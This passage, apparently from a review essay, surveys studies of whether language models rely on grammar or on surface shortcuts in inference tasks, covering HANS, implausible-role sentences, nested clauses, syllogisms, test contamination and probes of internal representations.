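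In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 82% on all of HANS and 91% on MNLI with no examples in the prompt. Its HANS score is far above the 52% of the fine-tuned BERT-base in *UNMASK*, but no better than that of the best fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model. Newer models have been tested less on HANS and more on other questions about sentence structure.

### Recent models on who did what to whom

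Sentences with implausible roles are a good test because world knowledge suggests the wrong answer. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) gave seven models sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail" and asked whether the bartender blended the cocktail. They also inserted sums into the sentences, one symbol between each pair of adjacent words. In one condition the model had to ignore the sums, and in another it had to solve them as well as answer the question.

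The two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, stayed near 100% accuracy throughout, although solving the sums made them slightly less accurate on some implausible sentences. GPT-4o became clearly less accurate on implausible sentences when it had to do both tasks. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 became less accurate when the sums appeared, even when they could ignore them. Mistakes were most common with passives and with sentences such as "The chef sent the friend to the gift", where small words determine the roles.

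Emura and Sugawara had selected models and sentence types that did well without the sums, which partly explains the high scores in that condition. The scores under load are more informative, since nobody selected models for them. Fourteen human participants made the same kind of mistake, getting 92% of the implausible sentences right without sums and 75% while solving them. A model that falls back on plausibility under load may therefore still use grammar in easier conditions.

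Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, made the grammar harder by placing clauses inside one another, as in "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed". The clauses are nested up to six deep, and half of the 360 sentences describe implausible events, such as a mailman seating a waiter. The table gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on the easiest questions, which ask what someone did or who did it.

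| Nested clauses | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Without reasoning, the model depended more on plausibility as the structure became harder to follow. Extended reasoning nearly closed the gap on these questions. It helped less on harder questions about chains of cause and effect, where accuracy was about 60% at six clauses. The benefit also varied between models, and reasoning helped DeepSeek and Gemini more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones.

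Plausibility may not explain the whole gap. The implausible sentences contain runs of verbs such as "pedaled past whistled at taxied", which are hard to split up even for a reader who ignores their meaning. Deep nesting is also an unfair standard for ordinary understanding, since people answered only 39% of the questions correctly on a plausible sentence with three nested clauses. The models all date from early 2025 or before, and the reasoning results are the better guide to later systems.

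Some models can also set plausibility aside in formal logic. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) scored models' answers against both the validity of each conclusion (whether it follows from its premises) and its believability. Six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time. The average across all models was 81.7%, and the worst model was almost 48 points behind the best. The answers of two small Llama 3.2 models matched believability more often than validity.

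On role questions and formal arguments, the best models come close to what the assumption predicts, without a parser or training on the particular test. Scale is only part of the explanation, because training on code, instructions and reasoning changed too.

### Where surface features still matter

Performance varies more when inference depends on everyday wording and knowledge. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on inference pairs containing metaphors. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, even when it reasoned in steps, tended to do worse on longer sentences and on pairs with less word overlap. The paper concludes that overlap may explain the models' strong results on metaphors. The evidence is only a correlation, and pairs with little overlap may also be harder to understand.

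Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that language models can use grammatical patterns as a shortcut. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, giving each kind of fact, such as those about countries or genres, its own pattern of parts of speech. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern but only 40% in a pattern borrowed from another kind of fact. When the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time.

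Neither larger size nor earlier instruction training prevented this in OLMo-2. A model can therefore be very sensitive to grammar and still miss the meaning, because sentence structure is a shortcut whenever it correlates with a topic.

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in models they had not trained. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on judging sentiment was 85% with patterns it appeared to associate with the task and 48% with others. GPT-4o showed signs of the same problem. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on inference pairs fell only from 84% to 81%. The researchers inferred these associations from each model's own scores, so some of the difference may come from how they selected the patterns.

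*Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) reports more recent scores on a new Hebrew benchmark. Gemini-3.5-flash-lite labelled 79.9% of inference pairs correctly and gpt-5.4-mini 73.7%, compared with 82.9% and 89.1% for two human annotators. Simple classifiers given only the hypothesis scored 41% to 42%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing, so artifacts in the hypotheses alone give little help. But both systems are the small, cheap versions in their model families, and the scores don't show how many of the errors involve grammar.

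*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) argues that prompted models still perform much worse than people on inference across specialised fields. Much of its evidence comes from BERT and RoBERTa, so the paper is weak evidence about models released this year.

### Test items in the training text

HANS and its labels have been public since 2019, and large models are pre-trained on much of the public internet. Their pre-training data may include the test pairs, or papers that explain how the pairs are designed to mislead models. Researchers call this contamination. Even limited exposure could matter, since BERT scored almost perfectly on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added similar pairs to its fine-tuning data.

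Few model developers publish their training text, so outsiders usually can't check whether it included the test data. Mueller and colleagues asked several GPT models whether they had seen the data for the sentence-transformation tasks, and none of the answers indicated that they had. Google's Bard, which was not part of the study, answered that it had seen HANS. Neither result is good evidence, because a model's answers about its own training data can be wrong. The low scores on some HANS pairs suggest that the models hadn't simply memorised the labels, but a high score can't rule out memorisation.

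New test items are a better safeguard. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) gave models unpublished problems from a linguistics olympiad, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. The jury that marks the human contestants also marked the models' answers. Proprietary frontier models reached medal level for the first time, although earlier studies had found that such models did poorly on linguistic puzzles. The models' prior knowledge of the languages did not determine their success. Open systems with limited computing resources finished in the bottom 5% of contestants.

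That result is strong evidence that the best models can find and apply grammatical rules, because contamination can't explain it. But the task explicitly requires grammatical analysis. A model that can do this when instructed to may still take a shortcut when prompted only to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

Writing new items doesn't remove every effect of pre-training. The hypothesis in a new pair may state a well-known fact, which McKenna and colleagues' models could recall without having seen the pair. Researchers can reduce this problem by replacing the names, as McKenna and colleagues did, or by using implausible sentences.

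### What the answers can't settle

Correct answers to some questions can show that a model isn't using a particular shortcut. A model that identifies the cocktail as the agent in "The bartender was blended by the cocktail" isn't relying on plausibility, and if it also does so in the active version, it isn't relying on the order of the nouns. But the answers don't show how the model represents these roles or which part of the network supplies them.

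Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, measured how similar four models' representations of two sentences were. Similarity depended much more on syntax than on whether the same participant acted in both sentences. People gave more weight to who did what to whom when they judged similarity. Little evidence of these roles appeared in any group of hidden units, but some attention heads captured them reliably, whatever the syntax.

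The models may still use roles when they answer. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, a network used a feature that accounted for very little of the variation in its representations. Role information is available in the attention heads, but researchers would have to change or remove it there to find out whether the answers depend on it.

Reasoning models complicate the question because they can write out who did what before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked through one of the nested sentences in 601 word pieces and answered correctly. This written record of the sentence's structure is similar to what the old chain of tools produced, except that one network produces both the record and the answer. The answer may then depend more on the record than on the vectors for the original sentence.

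In Mueller and colleagues' sentence-transformation tasks, models that wrote more accurate analyses also followed them more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.87. This correlation doesn't show whether the written analysis determined the answer. Researchers could test that by swapping the lawyer and the actor in the written steps and letting the model continue, which is much easier than swapping their roles inside the network.
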